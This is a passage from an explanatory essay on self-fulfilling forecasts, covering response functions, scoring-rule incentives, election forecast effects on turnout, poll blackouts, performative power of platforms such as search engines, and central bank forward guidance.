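| 70% | 62% | 90% | 20% |
| 90% | 74% | 90% | 20% |

Travellers and lenders are readier to commit money to a new airline if they expect it to survive. Its response function is R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is the published probability of survival and R(p) is the actual one. The airline has a 20 per cent chance even if the forecaster gives it no chance, and an 80 per cent chance if the forecaster calls survival certain. Setting 0.2 + 0.6p equal to p gives 0.4p = 0.2, so the only stable forecast is 0.5.

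A forecaster who doesn't know the formula can still find the forecast that matches its own outcome, 50 per cent, by revising repeatedly. If a forecast of 30 per cent leads to a 38 per cent chance of survival, the forecaster can publish 38 next time, which leads to 42.8, then 45.7, and so on. Each revision removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 50. This works because the chance of survival changes by less than the forecast does. The OBR and the Treasury do something similar in private before a Budget, so the published figure already allows for the government's reaction to the drafts.

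Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and R(p) is the actual probability of a run after publication. R is 0.1 for any forecast below 0.4, because depositors ignore small risks. It then rises in a straight line to 0.9 at p = 0.6 and stays there. Between 0.4 and 0.6, R(p) = 0.1 + 4(p − 0.4), which equals p at 0.5. The stable forecasts, where R(p) = p, are therefore 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the forecaster could publish either 10 per cent or 90 per cent and be right.

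A forecast of 50 per cent also comes true, but only if the forecaster publishes exactly that figure. A forecast of 51 per cent leads to a 54 per cent chance of a run. Correcting the forecast to 54 raises the chance to 66, and then publishing 66 raises it to 90. If the forecaster starts at 49 per cent, the same process lowers the chance to 10.

Palacio-Vera's distinction between "trackers" and "hermits" helps predict the shape of the response function. Trackers do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, while hermits do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be full. If everyone is a hermit, the function slopes downwards and can cross the diagonal only once. Several stable forecasts are possible only if, over some range, raising the forecast by a point raises the outcome by at least a point, which requires strong tracking.

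For example, a health ministry might close schools during an epidemic if the published chance that hospitals will overflow reaches 50 per cent. The chance is 80 per cent if schools stay open and 20 per cent if they close. Publishing a forecast of 80 per cent closes the schools, which lowers the chance to 20 per cent. If the ministry sees a forecast of 20 per cent instead, schools stay open and the chance is 80 per cent. No forecast is stable, because the chance drops from 80 to 20 per cent at the threshold and never equals the published figure. The least inaccurate forecast, exactly 50 per cent, is still 30 points too high because it closes the schools.

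A ministry could remove the jump by tightening its measures gradually as the forecast rose. For example, if R fell in a straight line from 0.8 to 0.2 as the forecast rose from 0 to 100 per cent, a forecast of 50 per cent would be stable. Forecasters can also avoid the problem by publishing a conditional forecast, in this case 80 per cent if the schools stay open and 20 per cent if they close. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts for disaster warnings.

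A third option is to randomise the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can learn randomised forecasts that stay calibrated even if the response function jumps. Suppose the epidemic forecaster tosses a coin each time and publishes 49 or 50 per cent. Hospitals overflow 80 per cent of the time after a forecast of 49 and 20 per cent after a forecast of 50, so they overflow half the time overall. An auditor who treats the two forecasts as practically the same would find them well calibrated. But the coin also decides whether the schools close, so the forecaster has gained calibration by making the ministry's policy random.

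### Why accuracy does not reveal the choice

The forecaster in the bank case has great power over the outcome, but the accuracy record will not show it. Among a hundred such banks, about ten will have a run if the forecaster gives each a 10 per cent chance of one, and about ninety will if the forecaster gives each a 90 per cent chance. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both cases and the expected Brier score is 0.09 in both. An auditor with the complete record of the 90 per cent forecasts therefore could not tell that the lower forecast would have prevented about eighty of the runs.

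An honest forecaster could publish either 10 or 90 per cent, because the forecaster's real estimate depends on which number they publish. Most people would want them to choose 10, but a forecaster who had bet against the bank's shares could choose 90 and defend it afterwards as correct. If more than one forecast would come true once published, somebody other than the forecaster should know that and have a say in which one to publish.

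The airline case has only one stable forecast, but the Brier score gives the forecaster a reason to avoid it. An honest report gets the best expected score only if the forecast has no effect on the event. For the airline, the expected score of a published forecast p is 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p². This is 0.25 at the stable forecast of 50 per cent, the worst possible value. The forecaster can get the best value, 0.20, by publishing either 0 or 100 per cent, so a forecast that ruins the airline scores as well as one that rescues it.

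Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proved a general version of this. If publishing a forecast moves the true probability towards it, as with the airline, a forecaster can score better under any strictly proper scoring rule (one that normally rewards honesty) by reporting something other than the true probability, unless that probability is exactly 0.5, 0 or 1. Chan found the same when extreme forecasts push the probability back towards 0.5. Penalties for misreporting reduced the distortion but did not remove it. Chan suggests paying the forecaster a fixed fee and penalising misreporting instead, but admits that nobody knows how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

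Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways to earn a good score: learning about the world and steering it. Suppose the airline forecaster has been publishing 50 per cent and switches to 100. If the airline's chances had stayed at 50 per cent, the new forecast would have scored 0.50, twice as bad as the old forecast's 0.25. Because the switch raises the chances to 80 per cent, it scores 0.20. The whole improvement comes from steering. A calibration check would catch this forecaster, since only 80 per cent of the events forecast at 100 per cent happen, but it would not help in the bank example.

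The same problem arises when a model makes predictions about individuals. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives two hospital examples. A model that predicts a high chance of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then counts as a correct prediction. A model that predicts a patient will soon be readmitted can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission, and the prediction then counts as an error even though it helped the patient. A hospital that compared the two models by accuracy would therefore favor the first, even though it may be causing deaths.

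### Finding the response function

An analyst cannot observe a whole response function, because each event has only one published forecast and nobody sees what would have happened under a different one. The list of dependent decisions gives a rough idea of the function's shape. Decisions triggered at a threshold suggest jumps, and decisions in which people need to do what others do suggest a steep rise. To measure the response, the analyst needs cases in which the forecast changed for a reason unrelated to the event, such as a change in the timing of publication, a forecaster's mistake, or an experiment that shows people different numbers at random. Elections have supplied examples of all three.

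On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight was updating its forecast for the House of Representatives as votes came in. It drew mistaken conclusions from partial counts, and at about 8.15 p.m. it gave the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of keeping the House. The price of a Republican victory on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50 per cent, and yields on US government bonds briefly jumped by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. The website soon changed its method. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) takes the episode as evidence that these forecasts still moved markets two years after their failure in 2016. Little else was happening at the time to explain these moves, though some traders may have misread the partial counts on their own.

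### What forecasts do to voters

A forecast that a candidate will win can draw voters to that candidate (the bandwagon effect) or create sympathy for the underdog. It can also persuade people on both sides that their votes will make no difference.

Westwood and colleagues tested the last of these. They first showed 4,151 Americans polling from an invented Senate race, described either as a share of the vote or as a probability of winning. A candidate polling at 55 per cent, with a margin of error of two points, has roughly an 87 per cent chance of winning. People who saw the 55 per cent vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5 per cent of the vote, which is about right. People who saw the 87 per cent probability expected 64.6 per cent, a landslide. Nearly one in ten of those who saw only the probability gave it as the vote share.

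The researchers then tested behaviour in a game with 1,171 other people. Each player started with $15 and played five rounds on a randomly chosen team. Voting cost $1 and made the team more likely to win, and each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, players saw a forecast of their team's vote share and its probability of winning. The researchers had drawn both numbers at random. Voting was 3.4 percentage points lower when the probability was 20 points away from even odds, and 6.9 points lower when it was 40 points away.

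The vote share had no detectable effect, but this doesn't mean that vote shares are harmless. Their estimated effect per point was 0.13, similar to 0.17 for the probability, though much less certain. But a modest lead in votes becomes a much larger lead in probability. In the Senate example, a vote share five points above 50% corresponded to a win probability 37 points above 50%, so a reader who reacts to the distance from 50% reacts far more to the probability.

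These results show that people misread win probabilities and that extreme ones can discourage voting when people have to pay to vote. They do not show that forecasts made Hillary Clinton lose the 2016 presidential election, a possibility the researchers raise. The players were not voting in a real election, and they voted less whether their team was ahead or behind. If both sides lose the same number of votes, the winner does not change, so forecasts could have changed the result only by discouraging more Clinton supporters than Trump supporters. The researchers offer some evidence that this happened, since the forecasting websites had left-leaning audiences and more than 30 per cent of Democrats expected Clinton to win comfortably.

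The 2016 margins in Michigan and Wisconsin were so small that nobody can rule out that forecasts changed the results there. Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points and Wisconsin by 0.8. Each candidate won a little under half the vote, so forecasts could have changed the result by keeping home about one in 200 would-be Clinton voters in Michigan, or one in 60 in Wisconsin, and no Trump voters. No ordinary survey could reliably detect an effect that small.

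### The French overseas territories

The best evidence from real elections comes from a change in French law. Until 2005, France's overseas territories voted on the same Sunday as the mainland. Because of the time difference, voters in the territories to the west, such as Martinique and French Polynesia, could often hear the mainland's exit polls before they voted. These polls were usually within a point of the final result, and the mainland has about 96 per cent of the population, so the contest was practically decided. In 2002 the defeated candidate Lionel Jospin resigned from office before people in these territories had voted. Since the reform, the western territories have voted on Saturday, without knowing the mainland's result.

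*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) examines a 2005 reform after which France's western overseas territories voted before the mainland results came out, as the eastern territories always had. Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, average turnout rose from 46 to 65 per cent in the west and from 55 to 64 in the east. If western turnout would have risen by the same 9 points as eastern turnout without the reform, the reform accounts for the other 10 points of the western rise. Using more careful statistics, Morton and colleagues estimate the effect at about 11 points, with estimates ranging from 6 to 18 depending on the method.

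If something else had raised interest in politics in the western territories, turnout should also have jumped in parliamentary elections, where people choose a local representative and the mainland's result matters much less. Morton and colleagues found no significant jump, which supports their explanation, though the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a moderate one. They also found that the western territories leaned more towards the mainland's winner before the reform than after it. The evidence for this bandwagon effect is much weaker, because it depends on only two elections after the reform, and they cannot tell from the data whether people switched sides or more of the winner's supporters voted.

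The 11 points are probably close to the most that a forecast could do, because an exit poll from 96 per cent of the population leaves almost no doubt, far less than a pre-election forecast of 70 per cent. Less complete news has had smaller effects. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* reports that turnout fell by 3 to 4 points in the second round of the presidential election after Belgian and Swiss media released exit polls during voting. Earlier studies of American elections, in which West Coast voters could hear the result called before their polls closed, gave mixed results.

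The evidence on vote switching is also divided. The survey experiment *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found a bandwagon effect and no underdog effect, but *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, reports that published studies disagree about the strength of both. The safest conclusion is that near-certain forecasts reduce turnout, but nobody has shown that they regularly change who wins.

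Voters also have little way of knowing whether the forecasts deserve their trust. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes a paper by Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who argue that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to tell from the record which forecasters are good. Forecasts of congressional races provide more data, but polling errors in the same year often go in the same direction, so a hundred races may amount to only a few independent tests.

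### What forecasts do to officials

An official can affect an election more than any single voter can. In October 2016, days before the vote, the FBI director James Comey wrote to Congress that the bureau was reopening its investigation into Clinton's emails. Comey later said that everyone, including him, had thought Clinton would win. Westwood and colleagues write that, by his own account, he felt a duty to send the letter because of that certainty. They also cite a report that the Obama administration's confidence in a Clinton victory contributed to its muted response to Russian interference.

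If these accounts are right, the expectation of a Clinton victory was partly self-defeating, because it made a damaging letter seem safe to send or a strong response to Russia seem unnecessary. But officials gave both explanations afterwards, when they had reasons to make their choices look sensible. The accounts also don't show how much of the officials' confidence came from published forecasts rather than polls, colleagues or general opinion.

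Experiments like the voting game cannot settle such cases, because only one person held Comey's job and he made the decision once. A better method is to ask officials, before a sensitive decision, to write down what they would do if the published chance were 50 per cent and compare it with what they intend to do at 85. If the two answers differ, the forecast is influencing the decision, and the official has a written record of it.

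### Poll blackouts

Many countries try to protect voters by banning the publication of polls close to an election. Morton and colleagues cite a survey of 66 countries in which 59 allowed exit polls, and 41 of those banned publishing them until voting had ended. French law bans publishing opinion polls on the day of the vote and the day before. Until 2002 the ban covered a whole week.

The evidence for banning exit polls is much better than for banning earlier polls. People can learn from exit polls that the contest is over while they still have a chance to vote, and the French data show that many then stay at home. They learn much less from an opinion poll published a week earlier. Banning earlier polls also takes away information that voters may have good reasons to want, such as which of two similar candidates has a chance.

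Bans are also hard to enforce. In 2007 so many French people looked for exit polls on Swiss and Belgian newspaper websites that several of the sites crashed. The 2017 fall in turnout also happened while the ban was in force. Germany can impose fines of up to €50,000 for publishing exit polls early, but exit polls from regional elections still leaked on Twitter in 2009. A ban on the last two days doesn't protect people who vote by post weeks earlier.

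Forecasters can keep working during a publication blackout. French polling companies have estimates by about 5 p.m., three hours before they may publish them, so they and their clients know roughly who has won before the public is officially told. A party that learns early that it is narrowly behind can direct its remaining effort to the right towns, and an investor can trade before the announcement. A longer blackout gives these insiders more time to act, an advantage they lose when a forecast is published to everyone at once.

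Cheap AI forecasters further weaken bans on publishing forecasts. These bans do not clearly cover a voter who privately asks an AI for the odds on polling day, and the AI's answer may draw on the foreign websites that the bans were meant to keep out.

Publishing the vote share next to the probability is a milder remedy, but it only partly works. In the Senate experiment, it cut the proportion of people who mistook the probability for a vote share from 8.6 to 2.1 per cent. But people who saw both numbers still expected the leader to win more decisively than people who saw only the vote share did. In the voting game, every player saw both numbers, and extreme probabilities still discouraged them from voting.

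A better remedy for exit polls is to change when people vote or when polls close. Canada closes its polls at the same time across the country, and France moved voting in its western territories to Saturday. Under both arrangements, few people are still voting when an exit poll can lawfully appear. The state also doesn't have to keep a forecast secret for long, so fewer people can profit from knowing it first.

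## Measuring how much power a forecaster has

Forecasters can differ greatly in how much they change what people do. Comparing them, or deciding whether one has too much influence, requires a measure. In 2022, computer scientists proposed one for online platforms, whose rankings and recommendations are predictions of what each user will want. It also works for many public forecasts, but not all.

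### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank may charge a borrower more interest because its model predicts a default, and the higher payments then make a default more likely. The 1954 theorem concerned one public forecast of one number, whereas this paper considers models that make a separate prediction about each of many people. Those people need not see the predictions, since they can react to the decisions based on them, as the borrower reacts to the interest rate.

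Once a bank uses such a model, its records of who defaulted reflect the model's effects on borrowers. Retraining the model on those records changes borrowers' behavior again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under some conditions on how the bank measures error, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people react weakly enough to each change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber. The data the bank collects while using a stable model give it no reason to change the model, even if a different one would have made fewer errors once in use.

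### Learning and steering

A forecaster can reduce its errors by learning about the world or by steering it, and a simple formula separates the two. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a proposed replacement. Write R(φ, θ) for the average error θ would make while people are still reacting to φ. After the switch, people react to θ, and the average error is

R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

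The two R(φ, θ) terms cancel, so the formula is true by definition. The first term is the error the new model would make if nobody changed their behaviour, and a forecaster lowers it by learning. The bracket is the change in error caused by people reacting to the new model. If the bracket is negative, the forecaster has gained by steering. For the airline forecaster who switched from 50 to 100 per cent, the sum is 0.50 + (0.20 − 0.50) = 0.20.

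An auditor can estimate both terms if the forecaster runs the new model privately before publishing its forecasts. Suppose the model's error is 0.25 in the private trial and 0.15 after release. Steering may account for the 0.10 drop, unless something else made events easier to forecast in the meantime.

### The definition of performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a forecaster's power as the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by changing its predictions:

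P = the largest value, over all f in F, of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], where the sum runs over every person u in U.

- U is the group of people under study, and |U| is how many of them there are.
- F is the set of changes the forecaster could make, and f is one such change.
- z(u) is what person u does now, and z_f(u) is what the same person would do after the change f.
- dist is the distance between the two. It could be hours or pounds, or simply 0 if the person does the same thing and 1 if not.
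- E is the expected value, which allows for chance in how people behave.

Suppose a river agency tells 10,000 households that the chance of a flood is 30 per cent. If it said 50 per cent instead, 400 households that now plan to stay would leave. If it kept the 30 per cent but headed the notice "severe warning", 700 that plan to stay would leave, and 200 that plan to leave would stay because they distrust alarming language. The agency's wording therefore gives it more power than its number does, since the heading would change what 900 households do. If these are the only two changes it could make, its power is 0.09.

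A forecaster's measured power depends on which changes to its forecasts the analyst includes in F. An agency could empty a town by falsely announcing a burst dam, but that is a poor measure of its everyday influence. F should contain only changes that the forecaster could plausibly make and defend, and anyone who reports a figure for power should list them.

A forecaster can have this kind of power without doing harm. The river agency uses its power to save lives, and Hardt and colleagues treat a high figure as a reason to investigate further. Fybish and Susnjak likewise assess how strongly a prediction influences people separately from how severe the consequences are.

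The measure also gives an upper limit on how much a forecaster can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained in the ordinary way on past data has an error at most 4LP higher than the best the forecaster could achieve by steering. P is the forecaster's power, and L is the most that the error score can change when the outcome changes by one unit, which is 1 for the Brier score with yes-or-no outcomes. If a bank's predictions could change the outcome for at most one borrower in a hundred, steering could improve its score by no more than 0.04.

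### An experiment on search engines

Nobody can try every possible change, but P is the largest effect of any change, so the effect of a single one is a lower bound on P. To measure that effect, an investigator can make the change for a randomly chosen half of the people and compare the two halves.

Comparing two groups reveals only the net effect, which lowers the bound further. In the flood example, 700 households leave that would otherwise have stayed, and 200 stay that would otherwise have left. The experiment would show a difference of 500 households and therefore a power of at least 0.05, when the true figure is 0.09.

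The best-known experiment of this kind follows an antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion because Google had pushed rival price-comparison services down its search results and given its own service a prominent box. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much such changes shift clicks, without Google's help. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged search pages in about 40 milliseconds, before the user saw them. For each new search, it randomly showed the original page, a page with two results swapped, a page without the adverts or shopping boxes, or a combination of these changes. It recorded which position the user clicked but not what they had searched for.

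The extension ran in 85 volunteers' browsers for five months and recorded about 57,000 clicks. The researchers kept 45,625 after dropping each person's first four days, when people might have behaved differently because they knew they were taking part. Almost all the clicks were on Google. The top result normally got 43 per cent of them. When it swapped places with the second result, it got 24 per cent, a loss of 44 per cent of its clicks. When it moved down two places, it lost more than half.

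The study's largest figure, 66 per cent, combines several changes. It compares a result at the top of a page without adverts or shopping boxes with the same result one place lower on a page that has them. It applies only to searches for which Google shows a shopping box, and those searches produced 3.2 per cent of the clicks.

Whichever result the extension put at the top got the most clicks. Several different rankings would therefore each have looked correct afterwards, like the two forecasts for the bank. But Google's own first choice got more clicks at the top than other results did there, so Google had also learned something about what users wanted.

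The volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted by email, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. The Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places, which supports the finding. The Commission's experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because it made the results noticeably worse for users. The researchers made small changes to avoid this, which is one reason their figures are lower bounds.

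Investigators can sometimes find a natural experiment instead. Hardt and colleagues take one from Narayanan and Kalyanam's study of search adverts. The search engine ranks adverts by a score, and an advert that barely wins the first position is almost the same as one that barely misses it, so comparing their clicks isolates the effect of position. The first position brought 0.0048 more clicks per appearance, about 21 per cent more than the second.

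### From clicks to power over a business

A shopping site cares about all its visitors, and only some of them come through Google. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore multiply the effect on clicks by the share of traffic it applies to. Their example uses partly assumed figures:

1. Google supplies 80 per cent of the referrals to the site.
2. The site is among the top two results for 70 per cent of those referrals.
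3. A site in first position can lose 66 per cent of its clicks. The effect in second position is assumed to be a fifth smaller, so 0.8 × 0.66, or about 53 per cent, is a cautious figure for both.
4. Google can therefore redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30 per cent, of the site's referrals.

If we use the 44 per cent effect of moving down one place with no other change, the answer is about 20 per cent. Both figures are large enough to matter to a business, but they don't show whether Google did anything wrong.

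The same multiplication applies to forecasters. A forecaster that reaches 90 per cent of bond traders but changes what only 1 per cent of them do has a power of 0.009. A forecaster that reaches 10 per cent of traders and changes what a third of them do has more power, at 0.033.

The same measure applies to model suppliers. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, argues that whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy behind an AI system decides what it optimises for. Suppose a model supplier's update changes a ministry's job forecasts in 20 per cent of regions, and 30 per cent of employers in those regions alter their hiring plans in response. The supplier then influences about 6 per cent of all employers, most of whom have probably never heard of it.

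### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Platforms can run far larger experiments on their own services than outsiders can. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes one in which Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each for five weeks. Each group saw more titles of one type, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of randomly chosen others. The changes were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests of its algorithm, so the company already produces much of the evidence needed to estimate its power over viewers. An outside investigator has to request the data or recruit volunteers.

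Short experiments can miss effects that last after an intervention ends. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) follows a temporary content moderation campaign on a platform. The recommendation system learned from how users behaved during the campaign and kept showing them a different mix of content after it ended. The platform became more engaging, which was not the campaign's purpose.

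*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses a simpler measure for route-planning apps, the performative response rate. If m of n drivers in a sample changed their route because of the app's predictions, the rate is m/n, which estimates the rate for all drivers in the area. When dist can only be 0 or 1, the rate is the average effect of one change by the forecaster, so it is also a lower bound on power. The rate is hard to measure because it requires knowing why each driver changed route.

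### Designing a measurement for a public forecast

Suppose an agriculture ministry publishes a wheat price forecast each autumn, and farmers use it to decide how much to plant. The ministry could vary the forecast's headline figure, wording and timing without misleading anyone. If its estimate runs from £180 to £220 a tonne, it could give some farmers a headline figure of £190 and others £210, with the full range in both letters. It could write "prices will probably fall" to some farmers and "there is a 70 per cent chance that prices will fall" to others. It could also send the letters before or after most farmers order seed.

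The ministry should measure how much land farmers plant, because they may not act on their opinions of the forecast. It should also track their lenders and grain merchants, since a bank that reads the forecast may refuse a loan to a farmer who never saw it. Because neighbours talk, it is better to assign the forecast to whole districts than to single farms, although this leaves fewer independent cases.

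The assignment has to be random. If the ministry sent the higher figure to districts where it expected more planting, a difference between the groups might show only that the ministry was good at predicting. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, build a test on this principle. Their method assigns yes-or-no predictions at random and uses a standard statistical test to compare the outcomes. They also give a formula for the number of people needed in each group:

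N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) ÷ (2d²)

Here s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates, d is the difference between them, and 3.84 is the threshold for a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. With a sample of that size, the expected result just reaches the threshold, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Roughly doubling N raises the chance of finding it to 80 per cent. The table applies this to the share of farmers who plant more wheat, assuming the ministry assigns farms one by one.

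| Share planting more after the lower figure | Share after the higher figure | Farmers per group by the formula | Farmers per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 175 | 360 |
| 30% | 35% | 675 | 1,400 |
| 30% | 31% | 16,300 | 33,000 |

An experiment with 500 farmers in each group would usually detect a ten-point effect but almost never a one-point effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call settings where the available sample is too small "regions of indistinguishability". If a ministry's experiment falls in one of these regions and finds no effect, its forecast may still have influence. Their test also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way. If the higher figure led some farmers to plant more and an equal number to plant less, the averages would match and the test would find no effect.

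Many public bodies will reasonably refuse to send different figures to different people, because farmers who compared letters might stop trusting the ministry. Researchers can instead send everyone the same forecast and text a reminder to a randomly chosen half. This measures the effect of noticing the forecast rather than the effect of changing it.

When no experiment is possible, the ministry can look for natural experiments. Thresholds provide these more regularly than mistakes like FiveThirtyEight's. If the ministry labels a district "high drought risk" when the forecast probability reaches 50 per cent, districts at 49 and 51 per cent are nearly identical apart from the label. Comparing them shows the effect of the label, combined with that of any subsidy it brings. The analyst should also check whether unusually many districts fall just above the threshold, which would suggest that somebody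 is adjusting the numbers.

Old records can help measure a forecaster's power, but only if the forecaster kept its predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that treats the published prediction as one more possible cause of the outcome, alongside everything else known about the case. Researchers used it to evaluate a system in Wisconsin that warns schools which pupils may drop out. If the warnings work, a pupil whose school receives one should become less likely to drop out than a similar pupil without one, which would make the predictions somewhat less accurate.

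The method fails if the forecaster calculates a smooth score from the same facts by a fixed formula. Two identical pupils then always get the same score, so nobody can see how a different score would have affected them. The method can work if the scores contain some randomness or fall into a few categories. A body that wants its influence to be measurable later should archive every forecast exactly as issued, with its date.

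### What competition does to a forecaster's power

Morgenstern already knew that a lone forecast moves people more than one of several competing forecasts does. Hardt and colleagues make this precise in a model of a firm, such as a lender, that accepts or rejects people based on their records. Applicants can work to improve their records, and the firm's power is how much it can make them change.

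A monopoly has the most power. If a loan is worth £500 to applicants with no alternative, they will spend up to £500 worth of effort to get it. If they could borrow from relatives on terms worth £400 to them, they will spend no more than the £100 difference. The firm's power is at most 2LΔγ, where Δγ is this difference and L is the largest change in behaviour that a pound's worth of effort can produce, so being able to borrow from relatives cuts the limit to a fifth.

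In this model, a forecaster's power can leave people worse off even when its predictions are good. A lender that cares only about accuracy and allows for applicants' efforts will raise its pass mark by the full value of Δγ. This keeps out weak applicants who could have improved their records just enough to pass. But sound applicants who would have barely passed under the old mark must now put in nearly £100 worth of effort to get the same loan.

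Forecasters gain power when they personalise their predictions. A lender that sets a single pass mark changes the behaviour only of applicants near it, while one that sets a separate mark for each applicant can push each of them to do as much as they are willing to do for the loan. Similarly, an AI forecaster that gives each user a different answer may have more power than a printed bulletin, and its effects would be harder for outsiders to see.

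Two forecasters that are perfect substitutes have no power. If two lenders offer identical loans and applicants can switch freely, everyone applies to the one with the lower pass mark. Both lower their marks until any further cut would lose money. A lender that then raised its mark would lose its applicants to the other without changing anyone's behaviour. Economists find the same with prices, where two sellers of an identical product can be enough to remove all profit.

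The result depends on people being able to switch freely between firms that offer identical services. In another version of the model, people choose a firm at random and stay with it, so each of ten equal firms has a tenth of a monopoly's power. If the ten collude or have a common owner, together they have a monopoly's full power. Forecasters that rely on the same models and sources may also shift their forecasts in the same direction without any agreement.

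### Forecasts of a whole economy or an election

The competition results depend on people being able to switch forecasters. The law names the OBR, so people cannot switch to a better forecast, and the OBR would not lose customers if it became less accurate. When people follow a forecast because others do, they may all settle on one of two equally good forecasts, giving its issuer nearly as much power as a monopoly.

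The experiments are reliable only if one person's behaviour doesn't affect another's. That is a reasonable assumption for web searches, because users rarely see each other's clicks. But a bond trader who sees a gloomy forecast sells partly because other traders will see it too. An experiment that showed the forecast to a few traders in private would understate its effect. Such an experiment would overstate the effect in cases where people avoid what others do, as drivers avoid a busy road.

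Forecasts of a whole economy also provide far fewer cases to compare than studies of thousands of farmers or searches do. Kasy points out that there is only one United States after the 2008 financial crisis, and better algorithms cannot create more cases.

The average effect can also be very small even when a forecast decides an election. A forecast could have decided Michigan in 2016 by keeping home about one voter in 400, all of them Clinton supporters. That is a power of 0.0025, far smaller than a search engine's power over clicks. By the formula above, an experiment would need about 295,000 people in each group to detect even a quarter-point fall in turnout, from 60 to 59.75 per cent.

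For cases like these, the definition is more useful when the group U is the few people who make the decision. For the OBR's forecast in November 2025, U could be the Chancellor alone and F the productivity growth rates that the committee could have defended. If the committee had chosen 0.5 per cent a year instead of 1.0, headroom would have been £28 billion lower. The committee's power depends on how much the Chancellor would have changed taxes and spending in response. Treasury officials could estimate that response if they wrote down, before each forecast arrived, what they would recommend at each plausible rate.

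## Telling prediction from policy in central bank forecasts

The OBR's committee has power only as far as the Chancellor responds to its forecast, whereas a central bank sets the interest rate that its own forecast depends on. When it predicts that inflation will be 2 per cent in two years, it is partly predicting its own decisions. A reader can't tell from the number alone whether the bank expects inflation to settle at 2 per cent or intends to push it there. If the number is a plan, the reader has to judge whether the bank will carry it out, as well as the evidence about the economy.

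### Forecasting an economy that the forecaster steers

An inflation forecast depends on an assumption about interest rates. A central bank can assume that its rate will stay where it is, follow the path financial markets expect, or follow the path the bank itself thinks best. The same inflation forecast means something different under each assumption.

The Bank of England has long based its main forecast on the interest rates that markets expect. If that forecast shows inflation missing the 2 per cent target, the Bank is hinting that markets expect the wrong rates. In November 2022 the Bank's rate was 3 per cent, and markets expected it to peak at about 5.25 per cent. On that assumption, the Bank forecast that inflation would fall to zero in three years. The Bank did not intend to let that happen. It was using the forecast to tell markets that rates would not need to rise so far, and the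 governor, Andrew Bailey, also said so directly.

The Bank's rate did peak at 5.25 per cent, in August 2023. Three years after the forecast, inflation was above 3 per cent, more than three percentage points higher than predicted. This is an unusually clean test of a conditional forecast because the assumption about interest rates turned out roughly right. Traders who had believed the hint would have lost money.

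Tests that separate a central bank's forecasting skill from the effects of its policy are rare because the bank normally reacts to its own forecasts. If it predicts 4 per cent inflation, raises rates and gets 2 per cent, the forecast looks wrong although it may have been useful. A bank that always forecasts 2 per cent and always achieves it may be good at controlling inflation but poor at predicting it.

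### How secret forecasts became public

Since the 1960s, staff at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, have prepared an economic forecast before its policy meetings. The document was known for decades as the Greenbook, after its cover, and outsiders could read it only about five years later. In the first years after Alan Greenspan became chair in 1987, the Fed did not announce changes to its interest rate target, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh's task forces are set to transform the Fed*. Traders had to infer them from the Fed's dealings in the money market. In 1994, the Fed began announcing changes on the day it made them.

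Central banks became more open faster in countries that adopted inflation targets. A rate change takes a year or more to affect prices, so a bank that has promised 2 per cent inflation has little to show in the meantime except a forecast. The Bank of England started a quarterly Inflation Report in 1993 and in 1996 added the fan chart, a forecast drawn as shaded bands that widen with the uncertainty. New Zealand's central bank went further in 1997 and published a forecast of its own interest rate, as Norway's did in 2005 and Sweden's in 2007. Since 2012 the Fed has published the "dot plot" four times a year. It shows, anonymously, the interest rate each policymaker thinks appropriate at the end of each of the next few years.

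After the 2008 financial crisis, these forecasts became a policy tool. The Fed had cut its rate almost to zero and had little room to cut further, so it came to rely on forward guidance, which is a central bank's public statements about its own likely future interest rates (Cato Institute, 2026). These statements can move long-term rates because the yield on a ten-year bond is roughly the average short-term rate that lenders expect over the ten years, plus a premium for risk. If a central bank persuades lenders that its rate will be one point lower than they thought in the third and fourth years, the ten-year yield falls by about 0.2 points today, before the bank has changed its rate.

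### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

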